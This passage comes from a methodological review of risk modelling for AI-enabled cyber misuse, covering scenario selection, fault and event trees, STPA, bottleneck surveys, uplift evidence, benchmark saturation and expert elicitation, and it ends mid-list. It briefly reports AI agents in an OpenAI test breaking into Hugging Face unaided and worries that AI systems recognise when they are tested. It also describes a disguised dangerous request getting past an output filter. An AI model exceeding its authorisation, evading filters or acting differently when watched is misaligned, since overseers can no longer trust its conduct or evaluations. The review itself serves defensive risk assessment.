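The two methods would produce different lists for the same hospitals. SaferAI's list would contain ransomware gangs and password thieves. The broader method's list could also include a diagnostic tool that makes small, systematic errors about one group of patients. Wisakanto and colleagues describe how such errors could add up as more hospitals adopt similar tools and doctors come to depend on them. This scenario has no attacker, so it does not fit in a grid of actors, targets and vectors. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

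They do expect it to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. But cybersecurity has unusually good catalogues to start from, including MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework of attackers' tactics, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the other domains have no equivalent. An analyst in those domains would have to write the categories first, and forgetting one would leave out every scenario in it.

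The broader method covers each path in less detail, as its designers acknowledge. It is also less even-handed in practice than its taxonomy suggests. Assessors decide which paths to develop from a first impression of how severe the harm could be, and they form that impression partly from prominent threat models, so they can still favour well-known dangers over obscure ones. Another objection, from Murray and colleagues, is that the method yields a "systematic, but potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios.

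Most of SaferAI's work comes after it selects the scenarios. Completing one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the domain. Partly for this reason, human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight.

Much of the work in the broader method is the search, and assessors decide beforehand how far it goes by choosing an assessment level. The shallowest levels cover only broad groups of aspects, while the deeper ones examine individual aspects, their interactions and the way harm spreads through society. A developer could truthfully say it had used the method after only a shallow assessment, so the level matters as much as whether the method was used. When the paper appeared, the tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing, and the case for it rested more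 on its design than on results.

An analyst can use both, finding candidate scenarios with the broad search and then narrowing them down with SaferAI's rules. Jackson and colleagues also see the broad method as a base for scenario models, but their endorsement is hardly independent because they include both Murray and Wisakanto.

### The bias toward familiar events

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past. One cause is the first pruning rule, which filters attacks by how often they happen, regardless of how much damage they do. Suppose one kind of fraud occurs 1,000 times a year and costs $100,000 each time, for a total of $100 million a year. An attack on a power grid with a 1% chance of happening in a year and a cost of $50 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year, five times as much. The rule would keep the fraud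 and could drop the grid attack. Twenty years of records would probably not reveal the mistake, because an event with a 1% annual chance has an 82% chance of not occurring in that time.

Unprecedented attacks are also harder to model. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody attempts this without AI, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate the number of attackers directly. Murray and colleagues say that modelling the risk of attacks nobody has yet imagined would need a different approach altogether.

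They defend the bias on the grounds that they look only twelve months ahead, and that new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over that period. This is reasonable for forecasting ordinary criminal losses. But unfamiliar events can still arrive quickly. Within eight months of the papers' publication, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face with no human attacker directing them. One break-in is little evidence of how much new kinds of attack contribute to total losses. The twelve-month limit is a bigger problem when deciding whether to release a model's weights, because people can go on using the model for years. For that decision, an analyst could reserve a few places on the list for unprecedented scenarios and give them wide uncertainty ranges.

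### Why a partial list gives a lower bound

Every scenario adds either some expected harm or none, so the total can't be smaller than the part that the analyst has listed:

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk ≥ listed risk

The same problem occurs inside a scenario. Suppose attackers can enter a network in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If there is also a 5% chance that they get in by a route nobody modelled, the figure rises to 23%. Risk analysts call this 5% a "leak" term. Murray and colleagues accept that it is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple.

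Jackson and colleagues report concern at their workshop that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on total risk. They consider these figures useful for finding the main paths to harm and comparing countermeasures, but less suitable for setting limits or showing that a system is safe. The total risk exceeds a limit whenever the listed scenarios alone do, but it may also exceed the limit when they don't.

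Even the lower bound holds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high and the scenarios do not overlap. SaferAI's list includes criminals who steal passwords to sell and criminals who buy stolen passwords, so an analyst could count the same loss under both. SaferAI instead assumes that the buyers use the first group's passwords for ransomware, which leaves out other uses of those passwords.

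The reasoning also applies only to total risk, not to the change AI causes. AI can reduce some risks by helping defenders, but SaferAI keeps only scenarios where it expects AI to help attackers, and it doesn't model new defences in comparable detail. The added harm across its nine scenarios could therefore be larger than AI's net effect on cybercrime.

### What a coverage statement should say

A coverage statement specifies how much of the risk a list of scenarios is meant to represent. It should let readers who disagree with the selection find the decision they object to. The table shows what a coverage statement should contain and how much of that SaferAI's two papers provide for the nine cyber scenarios.

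| The statement should give | What SaferAI's papers provide |
|---|---|
| The domain, unit of harm and period | Cyberattacks, in dollars of damage a year |
| The candidates considered | Combinations of actor, target and vector, 560 in the example |
| What was dropped, and why | Four general rules, with a few examples |
| What the method cannot find | Entirely new kinds of attack |
| The share of the risk that the list holds | "A good proportion of common and impactful attack types" |
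| When the list needs revision | Constantly, as attackers and defenders adapt |

The third row needs the most work. Readers can't tell from general rules why a particular scenario is missing, and with hundreds of candidates nobody will explain each one. The analyst can instead give a reason for each group of omitted scenarios, for example that transport companies face much the same ransomware as other companies. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and the known uncertainties for every path they assess. An analyst could keep a shorter version of this record for each group they drop.

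The analyst should give the share of the total risk that the listed scenarios cover as a number, preferably a range. Suppose the listed scenarios add up to $2 billion a year and the analyst thinks they cover between 40% and 80% of the total. Dividing $2 billion by each share gives a total between $2.5 billion and $5 billion a year. If the limit is $3 billion a year, the listed scenarios alone fall within it, but the total risk may well exceed it.

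An analyst can partly check the share against recorded losses by asking what fraction of last year's cybercrime losses came from the listed types. But this only measures coverage of past harm, and a list could cover 70% of last year's losses but only 30% of the losses that AI will add, because the records lack the new kinds of attack. The statement should therefore give both shares. Jackson and colleagues note that no objective criteria exist for a sufficient set of scenarios, so the second share will be a judgement, and people who did not draw up the list are better placed to make it.

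### Signs of a poor choice

Some faults are visible from the list itself, before anyone has estimated a probability:

- The scenarios match the available benchmarks. SaferAI avoided this by choosing its scenarios first, and it kept phishing even though neither of its two benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people. That makes the phishing estimate weaker, but leaving out such a common crime would have been worse.
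- Every scenario has a precedent, or every one has the same kind of attacker.
- Some harms disappear because they don't fit the unit. SaferAI converts everything into dollars, although an attack on infrastructure can also kill people.
- The analyst names only the scenarios that survived, so nobody can see what they competed against.
- Each scenario happens to end at a safeguard that the developer already has.
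- The list stays the same while attackers change. Murray and colleagues cite the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, which now increasingly only steals it. Good backups would have blunted the first threat but do nothing against the second.

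## Tracing the path from an AI capability to harm

Once a scenario is on the list, the analyst has to write out the events that lead from the AI system's abilities to a victim's loss. In payment fraud by impersonation, for example, a criminal poses as a company's director or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. An AI system that writes convincing messages can help the criminal, but the company gets its money back if the bank recalls the payment in time. The risk model therefore has to include the bank as well as the AI system.

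### What a detailed scenario contains

Murray and colleagues divide every misuse scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They estimate attackers and attempts separately because AI can raise the two numbers for different reasons. If AI makes fraud easier, it may attract people who would not otherwise try it, while faster tools let existing criminals try more often.

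To estimate these quantities, or to judge somebody else's estimates, a reader needs the ten items in the table.

| The scenario should state | In the payment-fraud example |
|---|---|
| Who acts, and how many there are | Small criminal groups, with an estimate of their number |
| Their motive and resources | Profit, with little money and moderate technical skill |
| Their access to the AI system | A public chatbot, or a model they run themselves |
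| Each necessary step | Find the payer, win trust, get the payment authorised, move the money before recall |
| Where AI changes a step | Mainly in finding the payer and winning trust |
| The developer's safeguards | Refusals, monitoring and account bans |
| The target's defences | Staff training, independent checks and payment limits |
| The chances of detection and recovery | Who might notice, how soon, and how much the bank can recover |
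| How the harm spreads | Unpaid suppliers, lost jobs and higher insurance premiums |
| How attackers and defenders adapt | Companies add checks, and criminals look for companies without them |

An analyst who leaves out an item is still making an assumption about it. In SaferAI's cyber models, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting past the safeguards or by using a modified model with downloadable weights. This assumption is realistic for a downloadable model, but for a system that runs only on the developer's computers, it removes the safeguards from the calculation, so the result can't show whether better filters would reduce the risk.

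The analyst should also count each obstacle only once. If some criminals never find a suitable victim, for example, the analyst can record this as fewer attempts or as a lower chance of success per attempt, but doing both would count the same failure twice. When an attack can't begin without preparation, Murray and colleagues sometimes treat the preparation as certain to succeed and account for failures by lowering the number of attempts.

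### A fault tree for payment fraud

A fault tree, a method long used in nuclear safety, starts from the harm and works backward to its causes. The analyst writes the harm at the top and asks what must happen for it to occur. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. For payment fraud, the harm at the top is that a company pays an impersonator and never gets the money back. It requires all four of these steps, so an AND gate joins them:

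1. The criminal finds an employee who can start a payment.
2. The criminal wins the employee's trust (OR):
   - A written message convinces the employee.
   - A voice or video call convinces the employee.
3. The company authorises the payment (OR):
   - The employee can pay without an independent check.
   - Somebody makes the check but misses the fraud.
4. The criminal moves the money before the bank recalls it (OR):
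   - The company reports the fraud too late.
   - The company reports it in time, but the bank acts too late.

The company only has to prevent one of the four steps, but to do so it must block every alternative way of completing that step. A report within minutes doesn't help if the bank takes two days to act on it.

Analysts look for a tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has eight, because there is one way to complete the first step and two ways to complete each of the other three (1 × 2 × 2 × 2). Teaching employees to distrust unexpected calls would remove four of the eight, as would requiring an independent check on every payment. The check is more useful, though, because the company decides whether it happens, whereas a criminal who can't succeed with a call may send a message instead. Counting cut sets doesn't show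 this difference or how likely each combination is.

An ordinary OR gate assumes the attacker can try every alternative during one attack. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for cases where the attacker can try only one. Suppose a gang has two independent ways into a hospital's network, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with 20%. If it can try both, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If it can try only one, its chance is at most 30%. In the payment-fraud tree, a CHOICE gate probably suits the second step better, since a failed message would put the employee on guard before any call.

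The next task is to mark where AI changes the tree. AI can speed up the search for the right employee and make both messages and calls more convincing. It may also affect the third step, the independent check. If a colleague does this check by recognising the director's voice, an AI system that imitates voices helps the criminal both to win trust and to pass the check. The two steps then tend to succeed or fail together, a link that a Bayesian network can represent but a simple tree doesn't.

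Drawing the gates also removes ambiguity from a written scenario, because a diagram has to show how the causes combine. Touzet and colleagues illustrate fault trees with an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They list four causes: the AI system produces convincing fake media, human oversight fails to detect it, AI targeting delivers it to persuadable voters, and a platform's algorithms amplify it. They connect these with one AND and two ORs but no brackets, so a reader could conclude that targeting alone is enough to destabilise the election, or that it matters only if the fake media exist.

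### What happens after the payment

The fault tree treats every unrecovered payment as the same harm, but a loss that one company barely notices could bankrupt another. An event tree separates these outcomes. It starts from a single event and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard or response could succeed or fail.

Suppose the starting event is that the payment leaves the company's account. The first branch is whether the company reports the fraud in time, and the second is whether the bank then recalls the money. If either step fails, the next branches are whether insurance covers the loss and whether the company can still pay its staff and suppliers. The outcomes range from the company spending a few days on an investigation to it closing and its suppliers losing money too. The last branches describe how the harm spreads, which a fault tree with a single loss at the top leaves out.

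Touzet and colleagues give an example that begins earlier, when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The example then branches on three yes-or-no questions: whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The example shows the format well, but an analyst would need many more branches to estimate anything, because undetected phishing is several steps away from a power failure.

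A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at a central event, with causes on the left, consequences on the right, and barriers shown on both sides. If the central event is the payment leaving the account, the first three steps of the fraud go on the left and the recall goes on the right. The analyst must then remove the recall from the fault tree, or it will appear in the model twice.

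### When every part works as designed

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding ways harm can arise even when no single part of a system fails. The analyst draws the system as controllers, which may be people or software, with the instructions they give and the information they receive. For each instruction, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it or to give it late. Analysts call these cases unsafe control actions.

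Suppose one employee updates suppliers' bank details and another approves payments. The first relies on the second to notice anything suspicious, but the second only checks that each payment matches the details on file, as the company's procedure requires. Both do their jobs correctly, yet nobody asks the supplier whether it has really changed banks. An analyst looking only for mistakes and broken equipment would find nothing wrong, whereas one using STPA would ask what the second employee needs to know before approving a payment and find that the employee never receives that information.

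For AI, Touzet and colleagues give the example of a developer's system for controlling what its model produces. An automated filter checks the model's outputs, and a human team monitors use after release. In the unsafe control action, the filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure and the human override comes too late. The filter fails here, but the same error would matter less if the team could step in at once. The harm therefore also depends on timing, which a test of the filter alone would miss.

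STPA produces a list of dangerous interactions but doesn't estimate how often they happen. An analyst who needs that estimate still has to turn each interaction into a scenario with steps whose likelihood can be estimated.

### Choosing a technique

The table summarises the comparison by Touzet and colleagues, with their advice on where each technique is useful put in general terms.

| Technique | Starting point | Most useful when |
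|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One harm | Several combinations of causes could lead to it |
| Event tree | One initial event | The outcome depends on whether safeguards and responses work |
| Bow-tie | One central event | Readers need causes, barriers and consequences in one diagram |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Each part of a system | The system has identifiable parts that can fail |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | Checklists and expert judgement | Designers are still deciding what to build |
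| STPA | Controllers and feedback | People and software could interact unsafely |

These techniques work well together. Event trees often contain questions such as "does the safeguard work?", which engineers answer with fault trees. An extended form of failure mode and effects analysis also ranks the failures so that analysts can prioritize the worst ones.

Touzet and colleagues illustrate each technique with an AI example but don't test the techniques against each other. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report did not agree on which structure suits which kind of AI risk, and they warned that teams who model the same scenario with different structures will find it hard to compare their results. For a crime with a clear order of steps, a reasonable default is a fault tree for the steps up to the break-in or payment and an event tree for what follows. STPA is a better starting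 point when an AI system does part of a company's work and several people each supervise a piece of that work.

### Standard lists of attack steps

An analyst who draws a tree from memory may forget a step. In cybersecurity, MITRE ATT&CK makes this less likely by listing fourteen tactics, or attacker aims, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. Under each tactic, it lists techniques, the specific methods attackers use to achieve that aim.

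For each scenario, Murray and colleagues went through the fourteen tactics and kept a tactic only if failure at that step would make the whole attack fail. They considered building a detailed attack tree for one typical network in each scenario, but rejected the idea because a single network can't represent the varied effects of AI on many different ones, little data exists about specific networks, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities.

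This made the work manageable but less realistic. Attackers don't follow the tactics in a fixed order, and they may use one tactic several times. Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability that covers every use of a tactic in an attack, although a second move through a network is often easier than the first because the same method works again. They also count each step as a complete success or a complete failure, so they can't represent a theft of only half the data.

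The model leaves out optional steps. In payment fraud, for example, the criminal doesn't need to know that the director is travelling this week, but knowing it would make the story more believable. If AI makes such research easier, the analyst has to include that effect in the chance that the criminal wins the victim's trust.

The fourteen tactics describe what attackers do, so none of them covers a bank's attempt to recall a payment. Jackson and colleagues add that such frameworks assume human attackers and don't trace how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack possible. Analysts can therefore use the list to check whether they have forgotten a step, but it doesn't show how one step leads to the next.

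### How finely to divide the steps

Each step in a tree could be split into several smaller ones. For example, to win the employee's trust, the criminal has to get a message to them, have them open it, and convince them that the sender is genuine, and each of these could be divided again. Murray and colleagues see three benefits in this detail: experts find narrow questions easier to answer, narrow steps are easier to match with benchmarks, and a detailed model shows which step most needs a safeguard or better evidence.

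Their five rules for deciding when to stop are, in plain terms:

- Keep dividing until an expert can estimate each step and the model captures every way AI could affect it.
- Avoid steps whose result would send the attack down a different path.
- Leave out steps that help the attacker but aren't necessary.
- Leave out a step if an earlier one already covers the way it could fail.
- Stop when choosing particular sub-steps would cause more error than asking for one overall estimate.

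The last rule usually applies when data exist on how often a step succeeds but not on how it succeeds. If a bank knows what share of fraudulent payments it recalls, the analyst should merge the two alternatives under step four of the payment-fraud tree and use the bank's figure. Murray and colleagues have further rules for dividing ATT&CK tactics into techniques. One is to divide a tactic when a different test measures AI's ability at each technique, which would justify keeping messages and calls separate. Another is to leave a step whole if it nearly always succeeds, as finding the right employee may. They also keep the steps broad for highly skilled state attackers, whose methods are varied and often unknown.

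There is a strong case against dividing a risk model into many small parts. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers would get into a network draws on knowledge of many past break-ins, including methods the expert could not list. If the analyst asks only about three named methods, the model leaves out what the expert knows about the others. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer separate questions. One might estimate the chance that a hurried message gets a reply, while another estimates the chance that a month-long deception ends in a payment. Multiplying the two figures would not give the probability that either fraud succeeds.

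Small errors in the estimates for each step also accumulate. If an attack has ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds 60% of the time. If cautious experts put each step at 90%, the result falls to 35%, although no single estimate was far off. Adding steps also increases the number of possible links between them. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs while ten form forty-five, and most current models treat the parameters as independent. Participants in their workshop doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can look more accurate than they are.

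An analyst can check the model by also asking the experts to estimate the overall chance of success. If the step probabilities multiply to 2% but the experts think that about 20% of such attacks succeed, the model probably omits a route or includes an obstacle that attackers can avoid. The analyst should find the reason for the gap before adding detail.

### Finding the steps that hold attackers back

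AI makes the most difference at steps that attackers now find hard. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to find these steps, and is the source of SaferAI's seven types of attack. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and these records helped the team choose the seven types. Some users wanted help with researching known software flaws, and others wanted to make fake business emails more persuasive.

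Rodriguez and colleagues also ran a survey to find the hard steps. They chose thirteen major attacks from 2010 onward, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Ten security experts at Google estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

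| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the final goal | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the hacked machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installing software | 2 | 3% |

On these figures, an AI system that halved the cost of preparing the tools would cut the cost of an average attack by about 18%. Making installation free would save only 3%. The team used the bottlenecks to choose 50 hacking challenges for testing AI models, so the tests covered skills that attackers find costly. The model it tested, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now far behind the frontier, but the procedure works for any model.

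The percentages are rough because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and a single case can change an average a lot. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, the average share for achieving the final goal falls from 18% to 11%. The 10% rule also depends on how the analyst divides the attack. With seven phases, an average phase takes about 14% and counts as a bottleneck, but if the analyst split that phase in half, neither half would count as one.

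A more serious limit is that a cheap step can still be difficult. A fraudster can send a message for almost nothing, but most attempts may fail because the employee doesn't believe it. A calculation based on cost could miss the step of convincing the employee, even though AI may help most there. The survey can't correct for this because it covered high-impact attacks, and failed attempts would better show where attackers get stuck. Murray and colleagues prefer to identify bottlenecks by the chance of success, which they expect to work across more kinds of risk. That is the better choice for payment fraud. Cost is more informative when skilled attackers would almost certainly succeed given enough time, because AI then mainly affects how many attacks they can afford.

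### Diagrams for risks without a clear sequence

The methods described so far suit a crime with a recognisable order of events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers a wider range, with one pathway for each of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. Chin first outlines each pathway as a hazard, an event and a consequence, then expands it into a flowchart. In the cyber example, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure.

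The flowcharts show where people could intervene. Upstream measures reduce the hazard, for example by limiting what a model can do, and downstream measures strengthen defences or contain the damage. In Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, widely useful AI displaces human workers until people can no longer afford basic needs. The hazard is AI that is good at many jobs. Because most people want such AI, Chin places most of the protection downstream, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose work, a conclusion readers would not reach from a list of dangerous capabilities.

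Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI system succeeds or fails at its task, and whether the path is linear. Chin recommends traditional techniques for linear risks and suggests methods such as STPA for risks with feedback loops and cascading failures.

The three-part format works less well for some of the six. Chin notes that environmental damage builds up without any single event. For conflict between states, Chin lists any event as a possible trigger, which gives an analyst nothing to estimate. Even the cyber pathway lacks most of the ten items a detailed scenario needs, including the number of attackers and the chance of detection. Chin acknowledges that each diagram covers only one scenario and gives no probabilities. The diagrams are most useful as first sketches for deciding which part of a path to model in detail.

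### When attackers and defenders respond

Chin classes cyberattacks as linear, but Jackson and colleagues point out that an attack may last for weeks while each side reacts to the other. A tree represents only one arrangement of attack and defence, so they discuss adding time and defenders' responses to the model, or simulating many attackers and defenders who react to each other. Both are technically possible, but the extra quantities are hard to estimate. They also discuss keeping the model simple and revising it often, though workshop participants worried that the field lacks the people and money to keep up.

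For payment fraud, an analyst could begin with two versions of the tree. In the first, companies keep their present checks. In the second, most large companies confirm every payment independently, and criminals turn to smaller firms that don't. The second version may have more attempts, smaller losses and different victims. If both versions support the same decision about the AI system, the analyst can leave these responses out of the model. If they don't, the decision depends on how quickly companies adopt the new check, which a survey of companies could help estimate.

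## Estimating what AI adds to the risk

A fault tree for a ransomware attack shows what a gang has to do, but it contains no numbers. To estimate uplift, the analyst needs the chance that each step succeeds without AI and the chance that it succeeds when the gang uses an AI system of a given ability. The analyst also needs values with and without AI for the number of gangs, the attempts each one makes and the damage per attack. Historical records can supply part of the baseline, but they contain little information about AI systems that criminals have only just started to use, so the analyst has to infer the values with AI from tests and expert judgement.

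### Where the baseline comes from

SaferAI's baselines draw on cybersecurity news, government agencies, police forces, and companies that sell security products or advice. Murray and colleagues used recorded rates where they could find them and otherwise generalised from individual cases. One expert then reviewed each of the nine baseline models, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

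Failed attacks are largely missing from these records. Criminals publish little about their work, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and they can only report attacks they have noticed.

A mistake about the number of failed attempts distorts the estimate of what AI could add, even when the estimate of baseline harm is correct. Suppose the records show that about 200 gangs carried out 400 successful ransomware attacks on small companies in a year. If 5% of attempts succeed, the gangs made 8,000 attempts, or 40 each. If 10% succeed, they made 4,000, or 20 each. The baseline harm is the same in both cases because it depends on the 400 successes. But a success rate of 5% could rise twentyfold at most, and a rate of 10% only tenfold.

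Murray and colleagues give each value a range and note where the evidence is poor. For the step in which a gang runs its malicious code on a small company's computers, their best guess is 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, and they warn that the source material is weak.

### A test with false estimates

To test whether expert review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer a ransomware risk model with twelve probabilities. They had falsified three and rewritten the explanations to match. The reviewer disputed all three.

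| Step | Original best guess | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

This is weak evidence, because it comes from one reviewer and one model, and the team had warned him that some values might be false. Murray and colleagues also don't report how many of the nine genuine values he disputed. That number matters because a reviewer who picked three of the twelve values at random would find all three false ones once in 220 tries, while one who picked nine would include them 38% of the time. His comments point in the right direction each time, and his own figure of 60% for the first step is much closer to the original than to the false value. At best, the test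 shows that a forewarned expert can notice errors of 20 to 65 percentage points, but it can't show that the original values were right.

The two explanations for the first step also show that a genuine citation is weak evidence for an estimate. Both include the statistic that suspicious scripts accounted for 6% of one security company's alerts. In the original, this is part of the evidence for a 50% chance of success, while in the false version it is presented as a sign that such scripts are hard to detect and used to support 85%. A reader who checked only that the statistic was genuine would have accepted either estimate.

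In ordinary reviews, nobody tells the expert to look for false values. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts who see a finished estimate may adjust their view toward it. Asking several experts to build separate models and then reconcile them would avoid this but cost more.

### Five kinds of evidence about uplift

Analysts can rarely observe how much AI helps criminals, so they rely on key risk indicators as indirect evidence. The table compares the main sources.

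| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether an AI system has an ability | How much that ability helps a real attacker |
| Red-teaming | What skilled testers can get one system to do | Whether ordinary criminals could do the same |
| Controlled study | How much better people perform a task with AI | The effect on other attackers and later systems |
| Cyber range | Whether a system can combine many steps in a realistic network | How many criminals would try it, and against whom |
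| Incident report | That somebody used AI in a real attack | How often such attacks fail, and what AI contributed |

SaferAI chose benchmarks because they are cheap and developers can run the same one on many systems. By contrast, Murray and colleagues expect results from red-teaming and controlled studies to become obsolete as soon as better systems appear. These are good reasons for a research group that wants one risk model to cover many AI systems, including future ones. They are less persuasive for a developer who needs evidence about a particular system to decide whether to release it, and who can afford to collect that evidence.

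Benchmark scores have other weaknesses. Participants at the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues worried that AI systems may recognise when they are being tested, and that developers may under-report results or tune their systems to the test. They wanted benchmarks designed for specific risk scenarios and a standard format for reporting results.

Controlled studies, such as one laboratory trial with biology novices, measure uplift most directly but need many participants. Suppose 10 out of 100 people complete a hacking task without AI, and 15 out of another 100 complete it with AI. The measured uplift is five percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 14, so the result is consistent with AI making no difference and with AI more than doubling the success rate. Controlled studies also can't cover every attacker, since nobody can run a realistic trial in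 which a leading state's hackers attack real espionage targets.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an AI system has to carry out an attack. Jackson and colleagues welcome the ranges built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) because they are closer to real conditions than most benchmarks. The analyst still has to check whether anyone was defending the simulated network.

Incident reports come from real attacks, but too few involve AI to produce reliable statistics. The reports often lack detail about the tools used, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it. A report that criminals used AI therefore doesn't show that the attack would have failed without it.

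### Whether the benchmarks still separate AI systems

Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for grading. They chose Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges in areas such as cryptography and web security, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. In BountyBench, the AI system has to detect, exploit or repair each flaw.

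One criterion for selecting benchmarks was that the best systems should still score well below the maximum. Cybench and BountyBench both met it in October 2025, when the team ran its latest simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%.

Cybench no longer meets this criterion. Section 3 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that both Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in a test that used 35 of the 40 challenges. Anthropic considers Cybench too easy to be very informative about the most capable systems. The two models have the same score even though the card describes a "striking leap" by Mythos Preview on many other benchmarks.

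It is less certain whether BountyBench is still useful for comparing the newest systems. Its top score of 12.5% left plenty of room for improvement, but that score is a year old and comes from an OpenAI system that newer ones have long since overtaken. An analyst would need current scores before using it this way.

Harder tests are running out as well. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a new version of Claude Mythos completed all of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, measured in human working time, for AI systems to complete it with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the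 faster trend, though exactly how far is very uncertain because AISI's tasks were too easy for them.

A near-perfect score can also mislead people who compare two systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Equal scores are good evidence of equal ability only when the test is hard enough for a stronger system to score higher.

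Each step in SaferAI's models depends on one of two benchmarks, so once a system has solved the hardest Cybench task, further improvement doesn't change any of the Cybench-based steps. The result might then be too low for the newest systems, with no sign of the error in the calculation. An analyst could switch to a harder benchmark such as CyberGym, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, but experts would then have to make new estimates.

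### From a benchmark task to an attack step

There is no obvious way to convert a Cybench score into the chance that a gang gets into a company's network, so SaferAI asks experts to make the conversion. It gives them the hardest task that an AI system can reliably do and asks how likely a particular step of an attack is to succeed when the attacker uses that system.

The analysts first rank the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they use the fastest human team's time on each task, although a dull task can take a long time without being hard. BountyBench has no equally good measure, so they have a language model rank the tasks in four ways, for example by repeatedly picking the easiest task left on the list. They combine the rankings by giving each task points for its position in each, and ask a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

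Murray and colleagues then choose about five tasks, from easy to hard. For each one, they ask the experts to imagine an AI system that solves this task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time, but usually fails at harder ones. The experts should also consider what else such a system could probably do. For instance, a system that can break a difficult cipher can probably also write ordinary scripts, which may be more useful to a gang.

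Suppose the baseline chance of getting into the network is 20%, and the experts' estimates for the five levels are 22%, 25%, 30%, 44% and 55%. For an AI system halfway between the third and fourth levels, the analyst can interpolate and use 37%, which is an uplift of 17 percentage points. When a developer releases a new system, the analyst can read off an estimate from its benchmark score without consulting the experts again.

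SaferAI first tried the idea on a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). That study suggested using its results to make rough estimates about future models based on their Cybench scores, but this no longer works for models that solve the whole benchmark.

The method depends on several simplifications:

- It assumes that AI systems master tasks in order of difficulty. A real system may solve the fourth task but fail the second, and the analyst then has to approximate its level.
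- It counts only what a system does reliably. A system that solves a task three times out of ten doesn't qualify, but a criminal who can make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.
- It links each step to one benchmark. With two benchmarks and five levels for each, the experts would have to consider 25 combinations instead of five.
- It uses whichever benchmark fits best, even when neither fits well, as with phishing.

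An analyst could instead show the experts everything known about a particular AI system, including transcripts and results from cyber ranges, and ask how much it would help the gang. This is probably the better question for a decision about that one system, because two benchmark scores leave out most of what the developer knows. SaferAI's question is more useful for looking ahead because it can cover systems that don't exist yet. A developer could use both and investigate any step where the answers differ widely.

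### How the experts give their estimates

SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates in rounds and sees the group's answers in between.

1. Each expert studies the scenario and the background evidence, then makes estimates alone and explains them in writing.
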